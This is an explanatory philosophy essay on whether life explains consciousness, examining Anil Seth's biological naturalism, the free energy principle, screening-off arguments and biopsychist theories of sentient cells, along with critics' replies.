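# Does Being Alive Explain Consciousness? The Objections and the Replies

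## What it would mean for life to explain consciousness

Biological naturalism is the view that only living things can be conscious. Many of the philosophers and neuroscientists who hold it also think that being alive helps to explain consciousness. They say experience arises from the way an organism feeds itself, rebuilds itself and keeps its body within safe limits. A life-mind theorist is anyone who accepts an explanatory claim of this kind. Critics answer that life merely accompanies consciousness. They say consciousness depends on how the parts of a system act on one another, and that being alive adds nothing once those parts are arranged in the right way.

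The idea that life and mind are linked is old, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recounts in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*. Aristotle attributed different kinds of soul to different kinds of living thing, and so treated life as a bridge between the physical and the mental. Descartes explained living bodies mechanically and left the mind as a separate problem. In the twentieth century, with the rise of artificial intelligence, computation took over the bridging role. Biologists also came to understand growth, reproduction and self-maintenance one by one, so life stopped looking mysterious and philosophers saw less use for it in explaining anything else. Godfrey-Smith finds these developments reasonable but thinks some of what resulted was a mistake.

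### Terms

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase is Thomas Nagel's, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses it as his baseline definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Schwitzgebel (2026) prefers to define the word by examples in *AI and Consciousness*. The sting when you pinch the back of your hand is conscious, and so is a tune you hum in your head. Your knowledge that pomegranates are red was not conscious five minutes ago, when you weren't thinking about it. Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, and from wakefulness, since dreamers have experiences too.

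Life has no agreed definition. Godfrey-Smith treats it as a cluster with two sides. On the metabolic side, living systems take in raw materials and use energy to control chemical reactions, which maintains their organization against the general tendency towards decay. On the reproductive side, they multiply and evolve. He sees no point in asking which side is essential, but only the metabolic side matters to his argument about the mind, so he leaves out viruses.

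Metabolism is the chemical processing of matter and energy by which an organism maintains itself. It takes place inside cells at the scale of nanometres, where water molecules strike every larger molecule trillions of times a second. Even the simplest known cells use many hundreds of chemicals. Cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions, which is one reason Godfrey-Smith thinks engines and mills are poor models of how a body works.

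Autopoiesis, or self-production, is a more abstract notion. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that regenerates its own components and boundary. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry together. Seth contrasts it with a factory, which turns raw materials into cars but never into parts of itself.

A system's functional organization is the pattern of causal relations among its parts, whatever the parts are made of. Its substrate is the material that realizes the pattern. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch have different substrates, but in both an oscillator drives a counter and the counter drives a display. Functionalists hold that the right functional organization is enough for a mental state whatever the substrate, and computational functionalists hold that the right computation is enough. But Seth points out that a computer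 simulating digestion digests nothing, because digestion involves particular materials and reactions. Much of the dispute over whether life explains consciousness is about whether consciousness is more like timekeeping or digestion.

The description's level of detail also matters. A sufficiently fine description of a brain's organization would include how each neuron maintains its membrane and uses its fuel, and anything with that organization would have to be more or less alive. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, accordingly separate objections about the algorithm a system carries out from objections about its physical make-up, and they put the thesis that biology is fundamental to consciousness in the second group. Leonard Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, says the dispute concerns coarse descriptions, which cover how a brain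 stores and processes representations but leave out its biochemistry. He says the two camps disagree about whether something with the coarse organization of a human being, but no biology, would be conscious. In this debate, "functional organization" therefore usually means the coarse kind.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The philosopher Bradford Saad says in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that it is unclear what a "close link" between consciousness and biology amounts to. One reason is that the phrase can stand for at least three different claims.

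Biopsychism is the claim that every living thing is conscious, including bacteria and oak trees. Biological naturalism is the claim that only living things can be conscious, though most of them could still have no experience. The explanatory claim is that some things are conscious at least partly because they are alive. One way to develop this claim is life-mind continuity, the thesis that mind is an elaboration of the organization already found in living things.

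None of these claims entails another. If every physical thing had some experience, stones as well as bacteria, biopsychism would be true but life would not explain consciousness. Suppose instead that consciousness needed only a certain organization, and that by some accident of chemistry only living cells could build it. Biological naturalism would then be true, but life would explain only how the organization came to exist, not why experience accompanies it. The explanatory claim also does not require that *only* living things be conscious, just as smoking helps to explain lung cancer even though asbestos also causes it.

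All three are attractive because every entity that people generally recognize as conscious is biological, as Schwitzgebel notes. Godfrey-Smith adds that the disputed candidates for having a mind are also living things, except for sophisticated AI systems. But the cases known so far are weak evidence about what is possible. Schwitzgebel complains that theorists of autopoiesis describe its attractions at length but give no sustained account of why a system without it could not be conscious. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that many of the properties Seth discusses may belong to living things only contingently, in which case engineers could give them to machines.

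### How a property can fail to explain

Suppose that a property regularly accompanies some effect. It may still fail to explain the effect, for any of four reasons.

The mildest fault is that the property may be insufficient, meaning that it sometimes occurs without the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a family of theories in which a cause need only change the probability of its effect. On these theories, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to develop it, even though many never do.

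Life may explain consciousness in some cases without being necessary for it. A single conscious thing that was not alive would refute biological naturalism, but the claim that life explains consciousness could survive in a weaker form, with being alive as one way among others for a thing to be conscious.

A property may also fail to vary with the effect it is supposed to explain. The encyclopedia's example is salt hexed by a sorcerer. Hexed salt dissolves in water every time, but so does ordinary salt, and the hex makes no difference. A property can instead stay constant while the effect comes and goes. A surgical patient under general anaesthesia is alive before, during and after the operation, so being alive cannot explain why her experience stopped and later returned.

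A property of this last sort may still be an enabling condition, something that must be in place for the effect to occur but does not explain why it occurs. Oxygen is an enabling condition of house fires, but it does not explain why one house burned down when the house next door, in the same air, did not. But whether a condition explains an effect depends on the comparison being made. Oxygen can explain why a candle burns on Earth and goes out on the Moon. In the same way, life cannot explain the difference between the patient at eight and the patient at ten, though it might explain the difference between animals and stones.

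A life-mind theorist therefore has to identify the difference that life accounts for and show how it does so. A functionalist can agree that a brain soon stops working without blood, so pointing this out is not enough. Seth sets a higher standard, on which features of being alive should explain, predict and control features of being conscious. He argues that if they did, a necessary relation between life and consciousness would become more plausible.

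### Screening off

The remaining way to fail is harder to detect, because here the property does vary with the effect. One factor screens off another when, once an observer knows the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the outcome. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term in a book that appeared after his death, in 1956. Let C stand for being conscious, F for having a certain functional organization and L for being alive, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then organization screens off life if

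P(C | F, L) = P(C | F)

If we know that a system has the organization, learning that it is also alive does not change how likely it is to be conscious.

In the textbook example, the mercury in a barometer falls when air pressure drops, and a storm often follows. Barometer readings are therefore correlated with storms but don't cause them. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 days with a rather unreliable barometer.

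| Air pressure | Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | Falls | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Drops | Does not fall | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Steady | Falls | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Steady | Does not fall | 760 | 38 | 5% |

On its own, the barometer predicts storms well. Storms follow on 110 of the 220 days when it falls (50%), but on only 50 of the other 780 (about 6%). Once we know whether the pressure has dropped, however, the barometer reading doesn't change the chance of a storm. That chance is 60% on the 200 days when the pressure drops (120/200), and still 60% on the 180 of those days when the barometer also falls (108/180). On days of steady pressure, it is 5% whether or not the barometer falls. The barometer does not screen off the pressure in the same way, because among the days when the barometer falls, the chance of a storm is 60% if the pressure has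 dropped and 5% if it has not.

Critics of the life view suspect that life is like the barometer and functional organization like the air pressure. Even if they are right about the equation, a life-mind theorist can reply that screening off also occurs when one factor works through another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of HIV. Among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through unprotected sex are no likelier to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way, yet unprotected sex is an indirect cause of AIDS. Life might likewise cause consciousness by building and maintaining the organization that produces it. The critics' main point would still stand, because any other means of producing the same organization would produce consciousness just as well.

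### The case nobody has observed

Testing whether organization screens off life requires systems that have the organization but are not alive, just as the weather example requires days when the pressure drops but the mercury stays put. There are four kinds of case, depending on whether a thing is alive and whether it has the functional organization of a waking animal brain.

| | Has the organization of a waking animal brain | Lacks it |
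|---|---|---|
| **Alive** | A waking person or a waking dog: conscious | A bacterium, an oak, a person under deep anaesthesia: not conscious, on the usual view |
| **Not alive** | No agreed occupant | A stone or a barometer: not conscious, on the usual view |

Three of the cells have familiar examples, but the one at the bottom left has only hypothetical ones. Dung imagines "psychological duplicates", beings built from the same material as conventional AI systems that share the coarse functional organization and all the behaviour of a normal human being. He argues that they would be conscious, and biological naturalists deny it. Present-day AI systems do not belong in this cell because, according to Schwitzgebel, their architectures differ vastly from those of every entity known to be conscious.

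The gap matters because two rival hypotheses differ only there. One is that the organization is enough for consciousness, and the other is that it is enough only in a living system. On either hypothesis, a waking dog is conscious and an oak and a stone are not. These observations are therefore equally probable on both, and collecting more of them would not change the odds between the two.

If every known system with the organization (F) is alive (L), then the systems with F are the same as the systems with both F and L. The screening-off equation for consciousness (C), P(C | F, L) = P(C | F), therefore holds whichever hypothesis is true. The informative comparison is with P(C | F, not L), but nobody has observed a system that has F and is not alive. Meteorologists with a perfect barometer would likewise have no record of the mercury failing to match the pressure, but they could let some mercury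 out of the tube and see whether a storm followed. Nobody can yet do a similar experiment that separates life from the organization.

The two cells on the right fit both the critics' view and the view that life and organization work only in combination, as fuel and oxygen do in a fire. On either view, being alive should make no difference among things without the organization, and it appears to make none, since neither the oak nor the stone has any experience. McClelland (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that functionalists and defenders of biological views both overestimate what science has shown (a "leap of faith", in the University of Cambridge's account of the paper). He argues that observations of organisms cannot show whether the organization suffices by itself or works only in an organic subject.

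Which row a thing belongs in also depends on how "alive" is defined. If any machine that maintains itself counts as alive, then one with the right organization joins the dog in the top row and can no longer serve as a test. Kleiner sees a dilemma for biological naturalists. If they define life by some definite property, such as self-maintenance, they may have to count near-future machines as living. If they avoid this by citing whatever properties machines lack at the time, their definition is ad hoc.

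### Living things without consciousness

Only a conscious thing that is not alive could refute the biological naturalist's claim that "only living things are conscious". Objectors often start instead from the top right of the table, with organisms that seem to have no experience at all, such as bacteria. This is a mistake in logic, because the claim does not imply that all living things are conscious. Similarly, "only citizens may vote" does not imply that all citizens may, so a ten-year-old citizen is no counterexample to it, but a noncitizen who may vote would be.

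Unconscious organisms do count against other claims. A single one is enough to refute biopsychism, which is why biopsychists reject the usual view that bacteria and plants are unconscious. The explanatory claim also becomes harder to defend. If a bacterium and a dog are both alive and only the dog has experiences, something besides life must account for the difference, and a life-mind theorist needs to say what it is. Seth concedes that the question is open, and says only that some forms of life may not need, as conscious animals do, to integrate many kinds of bodily and environmental signals to survive.

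Any answer raises the question of whether the extra ingredient would be enough for consciousness without life. If the ingredient is a way of integrating signals, a functionalist will say that the integration produces the experience and the living body is only where it happens. The life-mind theorist can reply that integration yields experience only when a living body has something at stake in it, which returns the argument to the empty cell. Another reply is that "being alive" is too broad a description, because some particular living process might start and stop with consciousness even though life as a whole does not. Anyone who gives this reply must say which process it is.

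### Where the view comes from

Life-mind theorists draw on several thinkers who did not all hold the same view. Seth takes a motto from the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis in 1972. John Searle gave the name biological naturalism to a thesis about brains, that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of lower-level processes in the nervous system. Seth uses the term in its now common sense, which concerns living things in general. The philosopher Evan Thompson is a leading advocate of the continuity of life and mind, and he and Seth have both argued that consciousness requires autopoiesis. Schwitzgebel calls this perhaps the most prominent argument for a biological view of consciousness. Seth combines autopoiesis with a theory that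 the brain predicts its sensory signals and uses those predictions to regulate the body.

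## Anil Seth's argument from staying alive to being conscious

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is the fullest recent case for the explanatory claim. He wrote it as a target article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes other researchers' commentaries on such articles. The accepted manuscript appeared online in April 2025.

Seth warns against assuming that computation is enough for consciousness, since what brains do may be inseparable from what they are. His positive argument moves from perception to emotion, then to the regulation of the body, and finally to the single cell. He then uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things persist, to connect the cell with the experience he started from.

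### Perception, emotion and the body

Seth begins with predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory signals and compares the predictions with what arrives. It uses the mismatch, called prediction error, to revise its estimate of what caused the signals. This procedure approximates Bayes's rule, which combines how probable each cause was beforehand with how well it would account for the signals.

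Suppose a dog is dozing in a garden. Its brain assigns a 20% probability to its patch of grass being in sun and 80% to its still being in shade. (All these numbers are invented.) Its skin then sends a hot signal, which would occur 90% of the time in sun and 15% of the time in shade. The probability of sun and a hot signal together is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of shade and a hot signal together is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The hot signal therefore had an overall probability of 0.30, and the probability of sun rises to 0.18/0.30, or 60%. The dog can also move to deeper shade, which stops the hot signals. Theorists call it active inference when an animal reduces its prediction error by changing its situation instead of its estimate.

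Seth holds that what we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals. He calls perception a controlled hallucination because the brain generates the content of experience rather than passively registering it.

Seth then applies the same idea to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. He proposes that emotions and moods may depend on the brain's best guesses about the causes of interoceptive signals. He thinks these guesses serve more to control the body's condition than to find out about it. For instance, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which keeps them from fainting. A brain could cause this rise by predicting the pressure the body will need and then acting to make the prediction true. Regulating the body through anticipatory changes like this is called allostasis. It is a generalization of homeostasis, which means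 holding a variable steady.

Seth uses this to explain what experiences are like. Visual experiences present objects laid out in space, as one would expect if the brain uses visual predictions to find out what is there. Emotions present things as good or bad, as one would expect if it uses interoceptive predictions to keep the body viable. He adds that brains may have started making predictions because animals had to regulate their bodies. He concludes that nobody can understand human experience without seeing human beings as living, self-sustaining organisms.

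Seth also speculates that all other experience may rest on a minimal one, a formless feeling of simply being alive. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, says this idea seems to be nonsense, though it allows that a lack of imagination may be to blame. The later steps of Seth's argument do not rely on the idea.

The account of emotion is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it does not yet involve cells. Seth grants that a robot with a physical body might have to maintain its energy supply and structure, and so might have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis and allostasis. To show that living matter is important, he has to extend the argument to the level of cells.

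### Down to the single cell

Seth observes that every neuron, like the body as a whole, has to keep itself alive. He cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some of the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons fire serve to prevent a build-up of damaging reactive oxygen compounds. Neuroscientists usually treat spikes as signals between neurons. If some spikes also help maintain the cell, a description of the signalling that leaves out metabolism will miss part of why neurons fire.

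Engineers deliberately separate a computer's program from its hardware, so the same program gives the same result on different machines. Evolution has made no such separation in brains, and Seth thinks this weakens the intuition that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. Autopoiesis is his extreme case, because he sees no way to separate what a self-producing cell is from what it does.

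The free energy principle is supposed to turn this contrast into a connection. A living thing can survive in only a small range of its possible physical states. There are, as Seth puts it, many more ways of being mush than of being alive. Staying alive therefore means keeping one's states within a narrow range, or in statistical terms keeping their entropy low. An organism cannot measure its own entropy, but it could in principle keep track of a related quantity called variational free energy, which depends on its sensory signals and its current estimate of their causes:

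F = −ln p(s) + D

Here s is a sensory signal and p(s) is the probability the organism's model of the world assigns to it. The surprisal, −ln p(s), is large when the signal is improbable. D measures how far the current estimate is from the one Bayes's rule would give. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal, so an organism that keeps free energy low also keeps surprisal low. Over the long run, if the system's statistics stay steady, average surprisal equals entropy.

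For the dog, the quantities work out as follows.

| Situation | Surprisal | D | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot signal, estimate still at 20% for sun | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Hot signal, estimate revised to 60% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Normal signal after moving, estimate revised | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

By revising its estimate, the dog can lower free energy only as far as the surprisal of the hot signal. To lower it further, the dog has to act to bring about a signal that its model makes probable. Seth points out that, under certain mathematical assumptions, free energy behaves like prediction error. A brain perceiving and a cell staying intact can then both be described as systems that tend to remain in the states they predict for themselves.

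Seth argues that variational free energy is closely related to the free energy that drives metabolism, which is free energy in the chemist's sense of energy available to do work. He cites Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature), and work by Sengupta and colleagues, who showed that minimizing variational free energy also makes a system metabolically efficient. A system that predicts accurately avoids changes of state that would use energy. Seth concludes that minimizing free energy is in some physical sense the same thing in metabolism, autopoiesis and perception, but he acknowledges that researchers still dispute what this equivalence means.

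Landauer's principle applies to any device that erases information, including a laptop, so it does not favour living things. But the way an organism uses its energy could favour them, because it rebuilds the parts that do the predicting. Seth relies on this to answer the objection that prediction and error correction look like textbook computations. He replies that a computer can run the algorithm, but in an organism the process is a continuous physical one that the organism's material helps constitute. He calls the algorithms "pale shadows" of that process.

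### Two conclusions of different strength

Seth distinguishes an epistemic view from an ontological one. The epistemic view is that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living systems. The ontological view is that consciousness depends in some stronger way on a living substrate. He considers the epistemic view easier to defend, though it relies on accepting predictive processing as a useful framework.

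The epistemic view could be true even if the ontological view is false. Understanding English spelling requires some knowledge of the Norman Conquest, but a language can have a spelling system without a history of conquest. Similarly, the history and needs of the human body might explain why our experiences take the form they do, even if a being with no metabolism could have experiences of another form. A functionalist can therefore accept the epistemic view without giving up any part of functionalism.

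The weak version of the ontological view holds that consciousness depends on functional properties, such as electromagnetic fields or very fine timing, that only living systems may be able to implement. The strong version, towards which Seth leans, holds that consciousness depends on the living material itself. He allows that what looks like an intrinsic property of that material may be a pattern of organization at a finer grain. He accepts this because the system's being alive would still make the pattern what it is. His remaining dispute with functionalists is over the question Dung raised about coarse descriptions, which is whether an organization that leaves out the biochemistry is enough for consciousness.

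Seth says he means to show only that a conscious artefact may have to be closer to a biological system than a conventional digital computer is, not that one is impossible. He adds that his case is "not watertight" and may be wrong altogether. *Steam-engine naturalism*, one of the commentaries, nonetheless presents him as trying to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness, and finds his position problematic.

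### The spider and the coral

Some objections to Seth's argument come from people who also tie consciousness to life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks he bases it on the wrong theory. Godfrey-Smith is willing to believe that perception in complex animals works by prediction and correction. He objects to extending this account to everything an organism does, so that action, too, has the function of making sensory input less surprising.

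An old objection to the free energy principle is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Godfrey-Smith gives a real example, the male funnel-web spider, who spends almost all his life in a den ambushing passing prey. He can live this way for many years, but no female will come to him, so to mate he has to go out and face whatever is there. In a population where some males always reduce surprise and others take the risk, only the risk-takers leave descendants.

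In his earlier book *Being You*, Seth answers the dark room problem by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Hunger, for example, will eventually drive an animal out of the room. Godfrey-Smith replies that the male spider in his den has no such problem because his body is in good order, and that reproduction is not a way of keeping anything the same.

Corals are another example. Many release their eggs and sperm into the sea in a sudden burst, in response to a cue from the environment. If the timing is poor, these gametes are wasted because they don't meet others of the same species. A coral never finds out whether its gametes met others, so good timing cannot smooth its later sensory input.

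A defender of the principle could say that the result shows up in the population, since genes for good timing become more common. Godfrey-Smith answers that "prediction" is then only a metaphor, and he credits Paul Griffiths with the further point that such a principle doesn't constrain what any individual does. He also considers models in which natural selection favours strategies whose reproductive success varies little. But a steady strategy, like that of the spider who never goes out and so never has offspring, can still lose to a variable one that sometimes succeeds on a large enough scale.

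Godfrey-Smith's examples leave Seth's account of emotion largely unaffected, because a brain can use predictions to control blood pressure even if not every action serves prediction. But they weaken his step from the body to the cell, which needs a single principle that covers both metabolism and perception. The examples suggest that the principle does not even cover everything animals do. David Reichert (2025) raises a related doubt in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* He reports that, according to critics, the free energy literature wrongly treats ideas that may each be sound, such as the idea that the brain has a model of the world, as necessary parts of one whole. Reichert trained in computational neuroscience and once studied the principle closely, but he says he has not followed the literature for about ten years.

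### Dung's schema

Suppose that the free energy principle did everything Seth asks of it. Most of his critics would still object, because they doubt that the connection it establishes has anything to do with consciousness in particular. Dung, in his commentary on Seth, puts the argument into a form that shows where the difficulty lies:

1. Only living systems can have some feature F.
2. F is necessary for consciousness.
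3. Therefore, only living systems can be conscious.

The argument's necessity premise is that consciousness requires some feature F, and its uniqueness premise is that only living systems have F. Together they entail that everything conscious is alive. Seth mentions many candidates for F, including autopoiesis, the electrical fields that mitochondria produce, and forms of computation that only one kind of hardware can carry out. The argument works only if both premises are true of the same candidate.

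Dung objects that Seth gives no reason to accept the necessity premise for any of these properties. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They want a test of exclusivity, which would establish whether Seth's properties occur only when consciousness does or also accompany other capacities. They doubt that the properties would pass, because prediction may well occur throughout the nervous system and autopoiesis is characteristic of organisms in general.

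The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that if conscious animals are good at minimizing free energy, so are sponges, bacteria and yeast. He adds that there is no evidence that the brain's unconscious processes are any less predictive than its conscious ones. He thinks bodily regulation is an even worse candidate for explaining consciousness. Our living bodies digest food, fight infections and control their temperature without our experiencing it, and they go on breathing under general anaesthesia. He concludes that there is no reason to link consciousness to autopoiesis and some reason not to.

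None of this shows that the necessity premise is false, since an enabling condition can be present without its effect. But Michel, Fleming and Shea do show that the ordinary kind of evidence can't support it. Researchers usually find out what matters to consciousness by comparing conscious states with unconscious ones and looking for what changes. This comparison won't reveal anything that is present in both, so Seth has to support the premise in some other way.

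Reichert asks what that other way could be. He notes that much of Seth's article describes how biology differs from computers, but the question is why the difference should matter for consciousness. For example, animals consist of cells that regenerate and computers don't, so why should that affect whether there is something it is like to be one of them? As Reichert reconstructs it, the argument starts from the premise that consciousness involves prediction, adds that the free energy principle links prediction with life's more general processes, and concludes that consciousness requires those processes too. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one principle can cover two things without either needing the other, as with the orbit of the Moon and the fall of an apple.

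According to the blog post, the gap is slight evidence against biological naturalism, because a neuroscientist of Seth's standing would have used a stronger argument if one were known in his field. This is a weak reason, since no single article contains every argument for a view.

### Seth's replies

Seth had already answered some of these objections in the target article. He says that his arguments apply to consciousness specifically, and not to brain function in general, because they explain what experiences are like. He argues that prediction used to control the body explains why emotions feel good or bad, and that perceptions of the body are an essential part of the experience of being a self. His "explain, predict and control" standard requires links of this kind.

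This partly answers Fleming and Shea, because the support it offers does not depend on the property being absent from unconscious states. But an explanation of why emotions feel good or bad assumes that they feel like something. Seth would still need to show either that regulating a living body explains why there is any experience at all, or that no experience is possible without emotional and bodily experience. He suggests that every conscious experience integrates signals from the body and the environment to help the organism survive. That would make bodily regulation universal in the creatures we know, but it would not explain why a creature without it could not have experience.

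Seth can answer Michel's objection about sponges and yeast by saying that he does not endorse biopsychism, so his view allows for unconscious sponges. He says there can be life without consciousness, just as there can be wind without a storm. Reichert thinks this answer creates a problem. Seth began with predictions in the brain, extended the account to all living things to show that life matters, and must now narrow it again to explain why only some living things are conscious. If narrowing it brings back the brain's model of the world, Reichert asks, why not look for consciousness in that model and leave the cell out of the explanation?

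Seth also rejects carbon chauvinism, the view that only carbon-based life can be conscious. He says a living thing with a different chemistry might take part in the same kind of many-levelled activity. This protects him from the charge of prejudice against unfamiliar materials, but it means he needs an account of what counts as living, which he postpones.

In September 2026 the news section of Seth's website listed the call for commentaries on the article but no response to them. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Seth now stresses that computational functionalism is a claim about what is sufficient for consciousness, whereas biological naturalism is a claim about what is necessary. He thinks that if computational functionalism is false, that is very likely enough to rule out consciousness in digital silicon machines, whether or not biological naturalism is true.

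Dung and Reichert had both objected to the related claim in the target article that conscious AI depends on computational functionalism. Reichert argues that even if the material matters, silicon might be one of the materials that work. Even if Seth's narrower argument about computers succeeds, it does not support the claim that life explains consciousness. Seth himself gives integrated information theory as an example of how computational functionalism could be false without life being special. The theory identifies an experience with a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system. On that theory, conventional computers are not getting closer to being conscious, but a machine with the right internal connections would be conscious, whatever its material.

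### Which premise survives

The uniqueness premise has critics too. Dung and Michel point out that one can understand predictive processing as a computation, in which case a computer could carry it out. Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic, and Kleiner argues that most of Seth's properties may not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel says that anyone who denies consciousness to ordinary computers must likewise show both that some functional or behavioural feature is necessary for consciousness and that computers could not realistically achieve it. If frogs are conscious, the feature must also be one that frogs have. The leading scientific candidates, he says, such as higher-order self-monitoring or the integration of large amounts of information, seem like things computers could achieve.

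Seth can avoid most of these objections by describing F more narrowly. He can say that F is the specifically biological form of prediction or self-maintenance, in which a cell uses metabolic energy to rebuild the parts that carry it out. No computer does that. He notes that synthetic biology comes closest among human creations, but it modifies living cells rather than making them from scratch. The uniqueness premise is defensible on this narrower description.

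The necessity premise then becomes harder to support. Everything Seth says about emotion, selfhood and the control of the body applies to regulation in general, and he allows that a robot might regulate itself. He offers no comparable support for the claim that the regulation must extend to self-producing cells. And the closer F comes to describing life itself, the closer the necessity premise comes to restating biological naturalism, which the argument was supposed to establish.

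Dung also tries to refute the necessity premise outright. He argues that the laws of nature permit non-biological consciousness, because we can already anticipate scientific developments that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to some non-biological beings. If he is right, no feature that only living things can have is necessary for consciousness. But his argument relies on evidence that scientists do not yet have, and a life-mind theorist may doubt that it will turn out as he expects.

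So the uniqueness premise survives if Seth means something narrow by F, but the necessity premise is neither established nor refuted. That gap matters more, because only the necessity premise mentions consciousness. Seth's epistemic view is better supported. The needs of a living body probably explain much about why human feelings are as they are, and this would be true even if something that had never been alive could feel.

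## Bacteria and plants

A bacterium in the gut takes in sugar, extracts energy from it, rebuilds its own proteins and membrane, and keeps its internal chemistry within limits it can survive. It finds food by swimming in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbling and setting off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar is rising, so on balance it drifts towards the source. An oak also builds itself, out of air, water and minerals, and it closes the pores in its leaves when water runs short. Most researchers think neither organism has any experience.

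Bacteria and plants count against the claim that being alive explains consciousness, but not against biological naturalism. The processes life-mind theorists cite are metabolism, self-production and the regulation of an internal state, and a bacterium carries out all three.

A life-mind theorist can answer that bacteria and plants are conscious, or that life gives rise to consciousness only in combination with something else, which dogs have and bacteria lack. Critics of the second answer say that this further condition explains consciousness, and that life contributes nothing.

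### Sentient cells

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška hold that life and sentience arose together in the earliest cells, a theory they call the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson 2022) examines their reasoning. Thompson uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have feelings that are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral, so anything sentient is conscious.

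Reber and Baluška begin with the behaviour of bacteria, which discriminate between chemicals, learn, remember and signal to one another. They argue that an organism without sentience could have only fixed reflexes. The first organisms could not have coped with a changing environment by reflex alone, they say, and so could not have left descendants that evolved. Because the first organisms did leave such descendants, Reber and Baluška conclude that those organisms must have been sentient.

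Thompson asks why behaviour could not be flexible without feeling. Chemotaxis, a bacterium's drift towards food, can be explained without mentioning feeling. Receptor proteins on the cell's surface respond at once to sugar, and a slower chemical reaction readjusts them over the next few seconds. The mismatch between the two processes depends on whether sugar is increasing, and it sets how often the bacterium tumbles. Thompson says that Reber and Baluška need some behaviour of single cells that nobody can explain unless the cells feel.

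They also name three structures that might produce sentience: electrically excitable membranes, the cell's internal scaffolding, and certain proteins with fivefold symmetry. All three help cells sense things, but they are candidates for producing feeling only if sensing is feeling, which is the point in dispute. *Cell consciousness*, a dissenting article, says the theory lacks empirical evidence.

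The biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who tie consciousness to a form of learning, add in *Living and Experiencing* that biopsychists never say concretely what a bacterium would feel, or what it would be for a living bacterium to be unconscious. They also ask how sentient cells could make up both an awake animal and an anaesthetized one. Reber and Baluška's view of how cells combine is that each cell in a body keeps its own sentience and contributes to a larger one, much as what a person learns without noticing contributes to what she consciously does. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of any single wave.

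If this theory is right, a brain's cells are sentient whether the animal is awake or anaesthetized, because they are alive in both states. But they interact differently, so the organization of the cells still has to explain when the animal itself feels something.

### From needs to feelings

Thompson belongs to the enactive school, which grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, and he considers whether that theory could support biopsychism better. In condensed form, the argument runs as follows:

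1. A system that must keep working to avoid falling apart, and that adjusts its behaviour accordingly, responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. Every living cell is such a system.
3. Responding to things as good or bad involves being attracted and repelled, and so involves feeling.
4. Therefore every living cell feels.

Thompson accepts the first two steps and doubts the third. Sugar is good for a bacterium in the sense that the cell will die without a source of energy, but it doesn't follow that sugar feels good to it. He also notes that the immune system and an ant colony may be self-sustaining in the way the first step describes, yet we do not think of either as a sentient individual. If all life is sentient, something more specific than this kind of self-maintenance must make it so.

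Meincke (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, defends the doubtful step with an argument from Hans Jonas. Unlike a stone, an organism persists only by replacing its matter, so it depends on things outside itself. Jonas held that subjectivity begins with this dependence. Meincke argues that a being with no feeling would be indifferent to whether it got what it lacked, and so would have no needs and no reason to make an effort. She says that Thompson has the order wrong, because things can be good or bad only for a being that already feels.

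This closes the gap at the third step but opens another at an earlier one. If nothing counts as a need without feeling, we can no longer tell that a bacterium has needs by watching it swim towards sugar. We see a structure that breaks down without sugar and whose chemistry tends to carry it to sugar. Whether that amounts to a need in Meincke's sense is the original question. Jablonka and Ginsburg similarly object that Meincke builds choices and a stand on life into the definition of living instead of arguing that every organism has them.

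Thompson also offers an argument that he does not regard as scientific. Following Jonas, he suggests that no one could identify an organism as an individual with purposes using physics and chemistry alone. We can do so because we are such individuals ourselves, and our experience of being one includes a feeling of being alive. He thinks this may justify extending the feeling to all life. But needing a capacity to recognize something does not show that the thing also has that capacity, just as needing eyes to recognize a stone does not show that stones have eyes. Thompson himself says the argument leaves open whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant.

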